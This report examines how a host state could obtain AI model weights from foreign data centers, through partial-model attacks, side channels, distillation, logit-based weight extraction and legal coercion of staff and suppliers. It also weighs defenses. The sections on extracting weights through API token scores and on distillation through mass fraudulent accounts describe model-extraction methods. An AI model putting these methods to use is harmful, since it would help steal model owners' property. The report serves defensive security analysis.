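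If the missing part were a single matrix that took in 8,192 numbers, the state could solve for it exactly from 8,192 independent examples. A 1,000-token prompt gives about 1,000 examples, so nine prompts might be enough. Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so the state would have to train the substitute instead. But training a tenth of a model on exact targets should take much less computation than training the whole model from raw text.

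In some cases the state may not need a substitute for the layers the owner withholds. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed up to half the layers of open language models and, after a little retraining, found only a small loss on question-answering tests. They removed mostly deep layers but kept the last one, so an owner would do better to keep the first and last layers at home than a block near the end.

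Keeping more layers at home makes the state's task harder, but it also moves more of the computing home. If the owner keeps 72 of the 80 layers, the state gets only a tenth of the weights, but the foreign data center does only a tenth of the computing.

### Shielding only part of the model

An owner can also divide the model within one server, with a TEE on the processor running a small part and unprotected AI chips running the rest. Researchers developed this approach for phones and for AI chips that lacked their own TEE. Some designs shield the first or last layers, and others shield the largest weights or only the nonlinear steps.

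*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested five such designs and found that all of them leaked too much. In the tests, the attacker copied the exposed weights, filled the gaps with weights from a public model similar to the secret one, and briefly trained the result. The rebuilt model was far better than one made only from the secret model's answers.

Some designs scramble the exposed weights, for example by multiplying each column of a matrix by a secret number and shuffling the columns, and the TEE then corrects the results. Wang and colleagues (2025) broke such designs in *Game of Arrows*, using the fact that multiplying a column changes its length but not its direction. If the secret column is (3, 4) and the secret number is 5, the attacker sees (15, 20), which points the same way. If a public model has the column (3.1, 3.9) in a known position, the attacker can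 match the two and work out where the secret column belongs and roughly how much the owner scaled it.

Both attacks depend on a public model that resembles the secret one, which usually exists when a company has adapted an open model. If a developer trains its largest models from scratch, there is no similar public model, so the attacks would work less well. But a host state that had already stolen an earlier version might use that instead, if the developer had built the new version from it.

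As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed that the company put everything secret into small added pieces and shield only those. This works for a company that starts from an open model, but not for an owner whose entire model is secret. Shielding the whole model on an NVIDIA chip now slows inference by only a few percent, so there is also less reason to risk shielding only part of it.

### Can a program hide its own weights?

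Program obfuscation would be the most convenient solution. The owner would turn the model into a scrambled program that gives the same answers but reveals nothing else about how the model works. The host state could run this program on any computer, and the owner wouldn't need a special chip or a second country.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can do this for every program. Their argument uses two programs that share a long secret password and a long secret reply:

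- The first program returns the reply if its input is the password, and zero otherwise.
- The second program takes another program as its input and runs it on the password. If the result is the reply, the second program outputs a further secret.

Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs will never guess the password, so they never get the further secret. But someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can give it to the second program, which outputs the secret because the scrambled code still works. Barak and colleagues combined the two into a single program that no method can obfuscate, because any working copy of its code reveals something that its outputs do not.

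The proof uses a program designed to defeat obfuscation. It shows that no general method is guaranteed to hide everything about a program except its answers, but it does not show that a language model is impossible to obfuscate.

Cryptographers have since worked on a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A group led by Sanjam Garg proposed the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve the goal under assumptions that most cryptographers find plausible. The guarantee is hard for a model's owner to interpret. The obfuscated model hides its weights as well as any program of the same size with the same answers could, but there may be no such program that hides them.

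The computation required is a more immediate obstacle. The first working implementation, from 2014, took hours to obfuscate programs that did little more than compare a short input with a stored number. A model that uses all of its trillion weights does about two trillion additions and multiplications per token. No published system comes close to handling that much computation, and the constructions with the best security proofs are mainly theoretical.

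Even a perfect obfuscator would not stop the state from using the model if the owner obfuscated the model alone. The state could copy the obfuscated program and run it anywhere without reading the weights. To prevent this, the owner would have to add a check before obfuscating the program, so that it answered only requests carrying the owner's digital signature. The state could find and remove this check in an ordinary program, but good obfuscation would prevent that, so even copies would need the owner's permission to answer.

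## What can leak from a server whose encryption holds?

A chip uses electricity whenever its transistors switch, and the amount depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. It also gives off weak radio waves, and some operations take longer than others. Someone who measures these effects can sometimes work out what the chip computed without breaking any cipher. This is called a side-channel attack, and confidential servers are exposed to it because their chips still compute with unencrypted weights and keys.

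The host state supplies the electricity and cooling, so it can clamp a sensor around any cable or install a cooling plate with an antenna inside. It can practice on identical servers and record signals for months. As a customer, it can send its own prompts so it knows what the model is processing. It can also hold back other customers' requests to reduce noise in the recordings.

Chipmakers leave most of this problem to the owner. *SNPeek* (2025) notes that the threat model for confidential virtual machines excludes side channels, so software developers have to deal with them. The available defenses either work only in special cases or are too slow. AMD replied to the paper that its techniques were already known.

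### From power readings to a weight

Suppose a chip uses slightly more power when a result contains more 1s in binary, and an attacker wants to know whether a secret weight is 3 or 5. The attacker feeds in 1, 3 and 5, and the chip multiplies each by the weight. A weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three. The weight is therefore 3 if the third multiplication uses the most power, and 5 if the second does.

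In a real chip, thousands of other operations run at the same time and drown out the difference. The attacker therefore records the same step hundreds of thousands of times with different inputs. They then try every plausible value of the weight and keep the one that best predicts the recordings. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values.

### What researchers have recovered

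In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) held a radio probe over two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for cameras and robots, while the modules ran an image-recognition network. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplying in language models. They also placed an antenna behind glass, a meter from a gaming card running a small language model.

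Other teams tried to recover a model's structure. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the layers of neural networks from the radio emission of gaming graphics cards, even through a wall. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) sought a model's structure using only the power and temperature readings that a data-center chip reports to its users.

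*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests whether an inspector could tell what kind of work an H200, an NVIDIA data-center chip, is doing by clamping a current sensor around its supply cable. *PowerHooK* (Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack against keys on AMD's server processors.

| Experiment | Hardware | Target | Measurement | Result |
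|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano (small device) | Image network with millions of weights | Radio, 10 days | 9,564 parameters |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano (small device) | Same type of network | Radio, 1 day | 316 parameters |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano (small device) | Two-layer image network | Radio, typically 100,000 to 300,000 recordings | All 288 weights of the first layer |
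| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 (gaming card) | Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights | Radio at 1 meter, 2 million recordings | One of three weights tried |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five gaming cards | Image and language networks | Radio at up to 6 meters | Layers 97.6% right, their settings 94.0%, no weights |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 (data center) | Small language and image models | The chip's own readings, 2 minutes | Model family over 89% right, layer and attention-head counts 100%, no weights |
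| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200 (data center) | 17 open models, 4 to 21 billion weights | Supply current, 5 seconds | Training, inference or other work, 97% right, no weights |
| Oberhuber and colleagues | AMD EPYC (data center) | Encryption software | The processor's own power readings | Bytes of an AES key |

None of these teams took a weight from a data-center chip. The researchers who attacked a gaming card assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights and looked for the eighth in each of three matrices. Out of 5,106 candidates, their method ranked the right value first in only one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They do not consider the attack practical yet.

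Supply current reveals little about weights because it reflects the combined activity of the whole chip. An H200 performs about a quadrillion operations a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current 10 million times a second, so each reading covered about 100 million operations. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz. Such readings can show when a chip is training a model, but they can't isolate a single multiplication.

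A radio probe on the chip's surface picks up signals from a much smaller area. An H200 has 132 of the processor blocks that such a probe targets, compared with 8 on the Orin Nano. *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker could cover a data-center chip with several probes, at a higher cost. The cooling plate would also be in the way, but a host state could build one with room for probes. The lack of published results on data-center chips may be partly because they are expensive to experiment on.

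The state would probably learn the model's structure, which would save it some guesswork. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that owners should switch off the chip's power and temperature readings for confidential computing. Switching them off stops another customer of the data center, but it doesn't stop a state that has its own sensors.

Supply current could also help a state time an attack. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU for 23.4 hours and trained a detector only on the GPU's permitted work. The detector found all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about 3 seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole facility, though only with simulated data. Both methods are meant for verifying agreements on AI,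 but a host state might use a similar sensor to detect when a server is loading a model and using the data key.

Radio emission can reveal conversations too. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured the radio emission from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, running the same Llama model. 97.2% of the time, they could tell which of 50 sensitive words the model was writing. A data-center chip would be harder to read this way because it usually serves many users at once.

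### Why keys are the easier target

A side channel that leaks 1,000 useful bits a second would take about 250 years to leak a terabyte of weights, which is 8 trillion bits. It would leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, and the state could then use the key to decrypt the whole terabyte from a copied disk.

Real attacks on weights have been much slower. The ten days of recording on the Jetson Nano yielded 9,564 16-bit parameters, or about 0.18 bits a second.

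| Leak rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 bits a second | 24 minutes | 1.4 million years |
| 1,000 bits a second | A quarter of a second | 250 years |
| 1 million bits a second | Less than a thousandth of a second | 3 months |

This comparison is rough, because one set of recordings may contain information about many more weights than the researchers extracted. But extracting each weight also takes computing time, about five minutes for an 8-bit weight in *BarraCUDA*. At that rate, a trillion weights would take 9.5 million years on similar equipment, or 95 years on 100,000 such machines.

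Better methods could shorten the computing time. In its best case, *Kraken* needed 10,000 recordings, about a thirtieth of the earlier average for 8-bit weights. If the computing time fell in proportion, 100,000 machines would need about three years. More noise on a larger chip would increase the time again, and a state with that much computing power could train its own model.

An owner who has adapted an open model is more exposed, because such owners often train only a small set of added weights and a thief can download the rest. If there were a million added weights, 100 machines could recover them in about five weeks, provided the recordings were good enough.

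Attackers have extracted key material from server processors. Software can read the power use of AMD's processors, but the readings are too coarse to show a single step of encryption. The *PowerHooK* attack makes the processor repeat a piece of the victim's code many times, which strengthens the signal enough to reveal bytes of an AES key. AMD (2026) lists EPYC processors from the 7001 to the 9005 series as affected and notes that SEV-SNP has a setting that keeps the hypervisor from reading the power figures.

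An owner should insist on that setting. However, a host state could connect its own meter to the processor's power supply, though it is unclear whether this would be precise enough for *PowerHooK*. The processor's performance counters can also leak information. *CounterSEVeillance* used them to follow secret-dependent steps in a confidential virtual machine one instruction at a time, on fully patched AMD systems.

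Loading a model gives an attacker an unusually good opportunity to measure the data key in use, because decrypting a terabyte at 16 bytes per operation uses that key 62.5 billion times. The state also has the encrypted weights on disk, so it knows the input to each operation. The owner could instead encrypt each megabyte under its own key and derive the million keys through a branching tree in which each key produces only two others. This would give an attacker far fewer measurements of any one key, with little extra computation for the server.

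*NVBleed* (2025) describes how timing and performance counters on NVIDIA's chip-to-chip links can reveal which application is running, based on tests with 18 scientific and AI programs. Gu and colleagues say that encrypting the links makes it harder to reconstruct a model from its traffic. An owner could hide the remaining patterns with dummy data, but this would use up bandwidth and mainly protect the model's structure. An owner with a limited budget should therefore protect keys before trying to hide the patterns of bulk traffic.

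### What the defenses cost

Metal shielding blocks radio waves. A shielded cabinet might cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, which would add roughly 1% to the $3.6 million cost of 72 AI chips (at $400,000 per eight-chip server). According to *Kraken*, metal shielding is enough against a distant antenna but not against someone who can put a probe beside the chip. So on a host state's territory, the shield would have to be part of a sealed enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens it.

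Power conditioning smooths the current that an outsider can measure. Capacitors can absorb the fast changes that reveal individual calculations. To hide slower changes, the rack could do dummy work to keep its total power use constant. If a rack averages 60 kilowatts and the owner keeps it at 86, the extra electricity costs about $23,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A sensor between the conditioner and the chip can still pick up the original signal, so the conditioner should also be inside the sealed enclosure.

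Thiergart and colleagues require shielding and power conditioning for SL5 facilities, where the guards work for the owner. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming the radio signal, which could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, or running dummy models beside the real one, which slows the service.

Constant-time code stops secrets from affecting how long a program takes. For example, a program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake reveals through its timing how many letters were right. A constant-time version always checks every letter. AMD recommends this approach for software that handles secrets. It slows a server very little, because the server spends only a tiny part of its time on attestation and key exchange. Ordinary matrix multiplication already takes the same steps whatever the weights are. But constant-time code does not hide differences in power use.

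Masking hides the weights from an attacker who measures the chip's power use. The chip splits each secret into two random shares, as in multi-party computation, and works on them separately, so the power used for either share reveals nothing on its own. Masking all the weights would double the memory and the multiplications. To maintain the same output, the owner would need a second rack, which costs about $3.6 million plus up to $75,000 a year in electricity. The chip would also have to change the shares regularly, or an attacker could measure each one as if it were an ordinary weight.

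Masking only the keys would take far less circuitry. One fast AES engine can decrypt weights as quickly as a B200 loads them. Even if masking made a five-million-transistor engine ten times as large, it would use about 0.015% of a Rubin chip's transistors. An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but this usually takes many more recordings, and frequent key changes limit how many the attacker gets for each key. A chipmaker could therefore close most of the power and radio routes to the keys at ordinary cost, although an owner can't add a masked engine to chips already in use.

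### Training an imitation on the answers

A state can also learn from the model's ordinary answers. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Any customer can do this, so a host state that buys access doesn't need to touch the servers.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well this can work. It trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most written by its own R1 model, which is about 20 times larger. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, and R1 solved 79.8%. When DeepSeek trained the same open model by trial and error instead, it solved only 47%.

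Rivals seem to do this without permission too. In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in China, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000 at $15 per million, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

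The student model is not a copy of the original's weights. Each token carries at most 17 bits, so 32 billion tokens carry at most 68 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of a one-terabyte model. The state also needs a capable model to start from, and the student learns mainly the skills that the prompts bring out. This may be enough for a state that wants a good programming assistant, but it would be less useful to one that wanted all of the original's abilities, including those it did not think to ask about.

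### Recovering exact weights from the answers

Some services return token scores along with text, and these can reveal some of the model's weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix of weights to get a score for every possible next token. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern. Suppose the list has only one number and the matrix entries are 2, 4 and 6. The scores might be 4, 8 and 12 for one prompt and 10, 20 and 30 for another. They are always in the ratio 1:2:3, so anyone who sees enough of them learns the matrix up to a scaling factor.

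In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used this pattern on commercial models. For less than $20, the team recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a similar unknown transformation. It estimated that recovering the same matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack required access to token scores, which OpenAI and Google restricted after the team warned them.

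The final matrix is only a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 16,384 internal numbers, it has about 2.1 billion weights, or 0.2% of a trillion-weight model. *Kraken* traces the methods that directly solve for a network's weights to research on small networks. Researchers are only now trying to extend these methods to large language models. An owner can also easily block the known attack by returning text without scores, or by adding a little noise to the scores.

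### What limits on use can do

Distillation is harder to prevent, because the student model learns from the same answers that customers pay for. The owner can hide its model's written reasoning, which made up much of DeepSeek's training examples. The owner can also look for accounts that send unusually systematic prompts, and cap each account's usage.

Per-account caps mainly force a state to open more accounts. If each account could receive a million tokens a day, 24,000 accounts would collect 32 billion tokens in less than a day and a half. Identity checks by the owner would do little to stop a host state, because it issues identity documents and registers companies, so it can create as many convincing customers as it needs.

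Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that an SL5 facility has to protect, but their design has no public users. For a public service, limits can make distillation slower and more expensive but can't prevent it. Moving the servers to the home country wouldn't prevent it either, since a state can buy the model's answers wherever the data center is.

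## Can the state get the weights or keys through people, law or suppliers?

If someone with the key hands it over, a host state doesn't need to open a chip or measure its radio emissions. The state can pressure the data center's technicians, the owner's local employees, the managers who control the key service in the owner's home country, and the chipmaker's engineers who sign firmware.

### Threats to staff, assets and sales

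Local technicians are the easiest people for the state to reach. They can't reveal a data key that only enters the TEE, but they can install an interposer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret. A state without such a law can threaten a technician's job or family. An owner should assume that people who live in the host state will do what it orders.

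A state can put pressure on a company by arresting its local managers, even if they have no access to anything. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because Facebook's subsidiary WhatsApp had not supplied messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it could not supply the messages because it did not have them. A judge freed Dzodan the next day.

In September 2021, Russian agents visited the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow. According to a later report in *The Washington Post*, they gave her 24 hours to get an opposition voting app taken down or go to prison. Google and Apple both removed the app. Google, a California company, seems to have changed its decision because of the threat to its employee in Moscow.

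A state can also threaten a company's revenue and assets. When the social network X defied Brazilian court orders in 2024 and closed its office there, a judge blocked it nationwide and froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a separate company that Elon Musk also controls. X gave in after a few weeks and paid its fines. An AI developer would probably give up its sales in one country before it gave up its weights, but it might find it harder to leave an employee in prison.

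### Britain's power to demand keys

Britain's published rules on encryption are unusually detailed, so they show how such powers work and what their limits are. Under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, officials who have lawfully seized encrypted data can serve a disclosure notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key. The notice must be proportionate and serve a purpose such as national security, and officials must have no other practicable way to read the data.

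The recipient of a notice can usually hand over the decrypted data and keep the key, because officials can insist on the key itself only in special circumstances. That matters to a bank whose key protects thousands of customers, but for an owner of model weights, handing over the decrypted weights is as bad as handing over the key. Anyone who knowingly refuses to comply faces up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The notice can also require secrecy, and anyone who then reveals it faces up to five years in prison.

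The law covers only keys in the recipient's possession. Under the Home Office's official code of practice, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), possession includes keys that another company holds if the recipient has an immediate right to get them. A British subsidiary with the right to get the master key from headquarters on request would therefore have to produce it. A subsidiary with no such right would probably have nothing to disclose. But if prosecutors show that someone once had the key, the court presumes that they still have it unless there is evidence to the contrary. An owner who brings a key into the country should therefore keep evidence that the key was later removed.

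The Act exempts keys used only for signing. A chip's attestation key and the chipmaker's root key are both signing keys, so officials can't use the Act to demand them, although either would be very useful to a host state. Officials would need a different legal power to order someone to sign something.

In practice, Britain can't enforce the law abroad on its own, because it can only prosecute people its police can arrest. The owner's managers abroad can ignore a notice as long as they stay out of Britain and their own government doesn't help enforce it.

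### Technical capability notices and the Apple dispute

A disclosure notice concerns data that officials already have or expect to get. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the government can also give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to remain able to help with future warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the minister must first consult the operator and consider the cost and technical feasibility. The operator needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

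A cloud company that hosts weights in Britain would probably count as an operator, because the government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) includes cloud-based services. An AI developer's position is less clear, because the code covers application providers only as far as they provide a telecommunications service. If the owner encrypts the weights before sending them, the government might find it easier to make the cloud company keep a way around its own confidential virtual machines than to make it remove encryption it did not apply.

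The government can serve a notice on a foreign company by delivering it to the company's British office, but enforcing it is harder. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, British courts can enforce a notice against a company abroad only if it relates to intercepting communications or to records about them. Copying weights from a server would more naturally need a warrant for equipment interference, the British term for official hacking, which the section does not list. A court could therefore act against a cloud company's British subsidiary but apparently not against an owner in California.

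The best-known notice went to Apple. Its Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read that data. The first notice reportedly covered users anywhere in the world, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. A few weeks after news of the notice leaked in early 2025, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

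The judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) write that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, they add, the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* says that the new order covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

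Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain, under its secrecy rules, had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal decided to allow public confirmation that Apple received a notice. It reasoned that anyone with even a passing interest in the topic already knew, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026). The parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

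Apple had no keys to hand over, but the British government could still order it to change the product. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain, and American pressure seems to have narrowed the demand. An AI developer could similarly withdraw its model from a country if it acted before the state took the running servers.

### What states have obtained from servers on their territory

The table compares three cases in which police wanted encrypted messages. Ennetcom and EncroChat sold secure phones, mostly to criminals, and Lavabit was an American email service.

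| Case | Physical custody | Legal orders | Software change | What the police got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ennetcom, Canada, 2016 | Copies of the servers, including keys | Permission to copy the servers and share the data with Dutch police | None | About 3.6 million stored messages |
| Lavabit, United States, 2013 | Ability to record traffic at the servers | An order to hand over the service's keys, backed by daily fines | None | The keys, just before the service closed |
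| EncroChat, France, 2018–2020 | Copies of the servers | Permission to hack the phones, and orders to the hosting and domain-name companies | A malicious update | Stored and live messages from about half the phones |

Ennetcom is the simplest case, because the company had left the keys on the same servers as the messages. Once the police had copied the servers, they could decrypt the messages without anyone's help.

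The FBI demanded Lavabit's encryption keys from its owner, Ladar Levison, the only person who could supply them. It was investigating one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, but the keys protected the connections of about 400,000 customers. Levison first handed them over as 11 pages of tiny, practically illegible print. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so after two days and shut the service down. The FBI could compel him because he and the keys were both in the United States.

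EncroChat took police more work. Albrecht, Park and colleagues reconstructed the operation in *The Case of Encrochat* (2024) from French warrants, court cases and internet records. EncroChat rented virtual machines from the hosting company OVH in Roubaix, and French police copied them in January and October 2019. Most had encrypted disks, but the copies also included unencrypted Tang servers, so EncroChat had in effect left its key service in the same building as the encrypted disks. A Tang server helps other machines unlock their disks automatically when they can reach it over the network.

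The police also recovered a password, "theskeletonkey", with technical help from Europol. Albrecht and colleagues found that ordinary guessing software could crack it in a hundredth of a second. The decrypted machines contained customer records and encrypted backups of users' notes. The police cracked about one in eight of the passwords protecting the notes.

None of this gave the police the chat messages, which the phones encrypted end to end. In early 2020 a French court allowed them to install software on the server and the phones connected to it. The court ordered OVH to redirect EncroChat's update traffic to police equipment, and barred OVH and the domain-name companies from interfering. On 1 April the police put malware on the update servers. According to Computer Weekly's *Three years on EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6500 arrests and seizures*, the French intelligence agency DGSI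 supplied the malware, which looked like a normal update.

The malware copied everything stored on each phone, then sent the police an unencrypted copy of each new message. Computer Weekly reported that it reached 32,477 of 66,134 users. The company, EncroChat, found the malware in May and sent out a fix, but the malware returned almost immediately, and the company closed the service in June. According to *EncroChat*, a legal history of the case, France's highest criminal court later held that the police had captured the data in readable form and so had not decrypted anything.

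Remote attestation would make this harder on an AI server, because the key service would refuse to send the data key to altered software. But Android phones also reject an app update unless it is signed with the same key as the previous version, and Albrecht and colleagues could not establish whether the police had EncroChat's signing key. The chipmaker's signature on an AI server's firmware plays a similar role, so a state that could compel the chipmaker to sign altered firmware might not need to break the server's cryptography.

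### Which state can compel the suppliers?

A chipmaker could undo the protection by signing altered firmware that copies the weights or keys. Since AMD's attestation reports identify the firmware by version number, an altered copy with an approved number could pass the owner's checks. The chipmaker could also certify an attestation key that the state had generated, which would let the state forge reports, as TEE.fail did with a stolen key.

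| Who | What they could do under orders | Who can most easily give the order |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | Sign altered firmware or certify a false attestation key | The United States |
| Chip factory or testing plant | Copy the secrets placed in each chip, if the plant handles them | The government where the plant stands, such as Taiwan or Malaysia |
| Cloud operator | Admit technicians, change the hypervisor, put a false machine on its list | The host state, and the government of the operator's home country |
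| Key holder | Release the master key or change the rules for releasing it | The government where the holder lives or travels |

An American owner with servers in the Gulf is in a fairly good position, because the host state has no direct authority over Intel, AMD or NVIDIA in the United States. It could still press a chipmaker's local office or threaten the company's sales. A French owner with servers in Texas is worse off, because the United States would host the servers and could also give orders to all three chipmakers. If the servers used Huawei chips, the Chinese government would have that power over the chipmaker.

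American law does not clearly settle how far such orders can go. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would let the FBI guess the PIN of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused. The FBI then paid someone else to unlock the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the government can force a company to sign altered software.

Contracts offer limited protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the cloud company to guarantee that nobody leaks the key that secures its attestation reports. They also note that Amazon designed its Nitro servers to keep its own operators out and promises this in its service terms. An outside firm has checked the design. But a host state is not a party to the contract, and its courts can order the local company to break it.

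### Keeping decryption away from local staff

The simplest remedy is to make sure nobody in the host state can decrypt the weights or change the key service's rules. Local staff would then have no key to give up, whether under threat or under a disclosure law like Britain's. The owner should tell the state this in advance, since a threat makes less sense if the victim plainly can't comply.

The staff could still open the doors and help with a physical attack. The state could also detain employees to pressure headquarters, as Brazil did with Dzodan. An owner can reduce this risk by employing as few people in the country as possible, but the cloud company still needs technicians there.

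For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest the owner might keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so even its own staff can't read them directly. A manager under threat then couldn't email a copy to anyone. The state would instead pressure whoever can approve new software for that hardware.

### Splitting approval among countries

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people for sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and suggest enforcing this by splitting the keys. An owner worried about a host state could put the holders in different countries. British officials, for example, can give separate notices to the holders of a split key, or ask one holder to seek the others' help, but they have much less power over holders abroad.

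Suppose any three of five holders can approve a request, and a state has a 10% chance of coercing each one. If the chances are independent, it has about a 0.9% chance of coercing at least three. But they are not independent if all five work for the same chief executive, who can order them to approve. The owner could give some shares to outside organizations that do not take its orders. It should also forbid three holders from visiting the same country at once.

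People can't approve every key release, because 10,000 servers that each restart once a month would send the key service more than 300 requests a day. The five holders would therefore approve only rule changes, such as a new software version or a new server, and the key service would handle ordinary requests automatically. A state that forged an attestation report for an approved server would get the data key without any holder's approval.

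### Public logs of signed software

A public log makes it harder to change software secretly. The chipmaker would publish a fingerprint of every firmware version it signs in a list that it can add to but not delete from. The owner's key service would refuse any server whose firmware was not on the list. Proving that a version is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each. Apple already publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute servers this way, and its customers' devices refuse to send data to a server running anything else.

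A state could still compel the chipmaker to sign altered firmware, but the chipmaker would have to list it in a log that the owner and outside researchers could read. This remedy works only if the attestation report contains the firmware's fingerprint and somebody examines the log. The state might instead demand a false certificate, so the log should also include certificates for attestation keys. Even then, the log would not reveal that the state had extracted a key from a genuine chip.

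### Automatic refusal under duress

Some alarm systems have a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work but secretly calls for help. A key holder could have a similar code that makes the key service refuse all requests from the host state. The service could also stop if a holder failed to check in each day. Either method would reduce what the state could gain by kidnapping a holder, but a state that knew about the code could punish the holder for using it.

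A delay that the holder can't override is probably safer. If every rule change took effect only after 72 hours, and any other holder could veto it, a state would have to keep its threat secret for three days. The coerced holder could approve whatever the state asked and leave the others to veto it. The state might then turn to the owner's management, who could replace the holders or remove the delay. Those changes should therefore need the same approvals and wait. Urgent security fixes would also take three days, unless the owner allowed exceptions that a state could exploit.

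British law gives some protection to automatic alarms. A person under a secrecy order has a defense if software designed to show that a key is no longer secure made the disclosure entirely by itself, and they could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it. Entering a duress code after receiving a notice would be much riskier, because the person would have chosen to raise the alarm.

### What the state can always do

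None of these measures prevents the state from cutting the power, blocking the network or sending soldiers to take the machines. A thousand servers would still be worth about $400 million without the keys and weights. An enclosure that destroyed the chips would deny the state their computing power, but the data center's owner would lose the chips too.

The state can also keep the servers and bargain over them. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia kept more than 400 leased foreign aircraft, worth about $10 billion. The leasing companies canceled their contracts but could not get most of the planes back, and some later accepted payments from the Russian side. A host state could similarly offer to return the servers, release an employee or restore the service in exchange for the weights. The owner can refuse and limit the damage by keeping spare servers in other countries.

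## What do AI developers and governments rely on today?

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Microsoft runs AI servers inside data centers that belong to G42, a local AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). There is no public sign that the UAE has tried to take anyone's weights, but if it did try, its national security adviser would already control the data centers that hold the servers.

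### Who controls the buildings in the Gulf

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) uses public documents and press reports to compare four American projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, the Saudi partner, and the crown prince chairs the company.

| Project | Who controls the building | Who runs the AI systems | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | A contract between the companies, unpublished |
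| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms, as planned | A general US–UAE partnership |
| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Undisclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, HUMAIN its own models | None published |
| NVIDIA chips at HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | None published |

Whoever controls a building normally chooses its guards, so in at least three of these projects the guards probably answer to a company close to the host government. Chavez warns that the host's sovereignty over the physical assets may ultimately override American influence.

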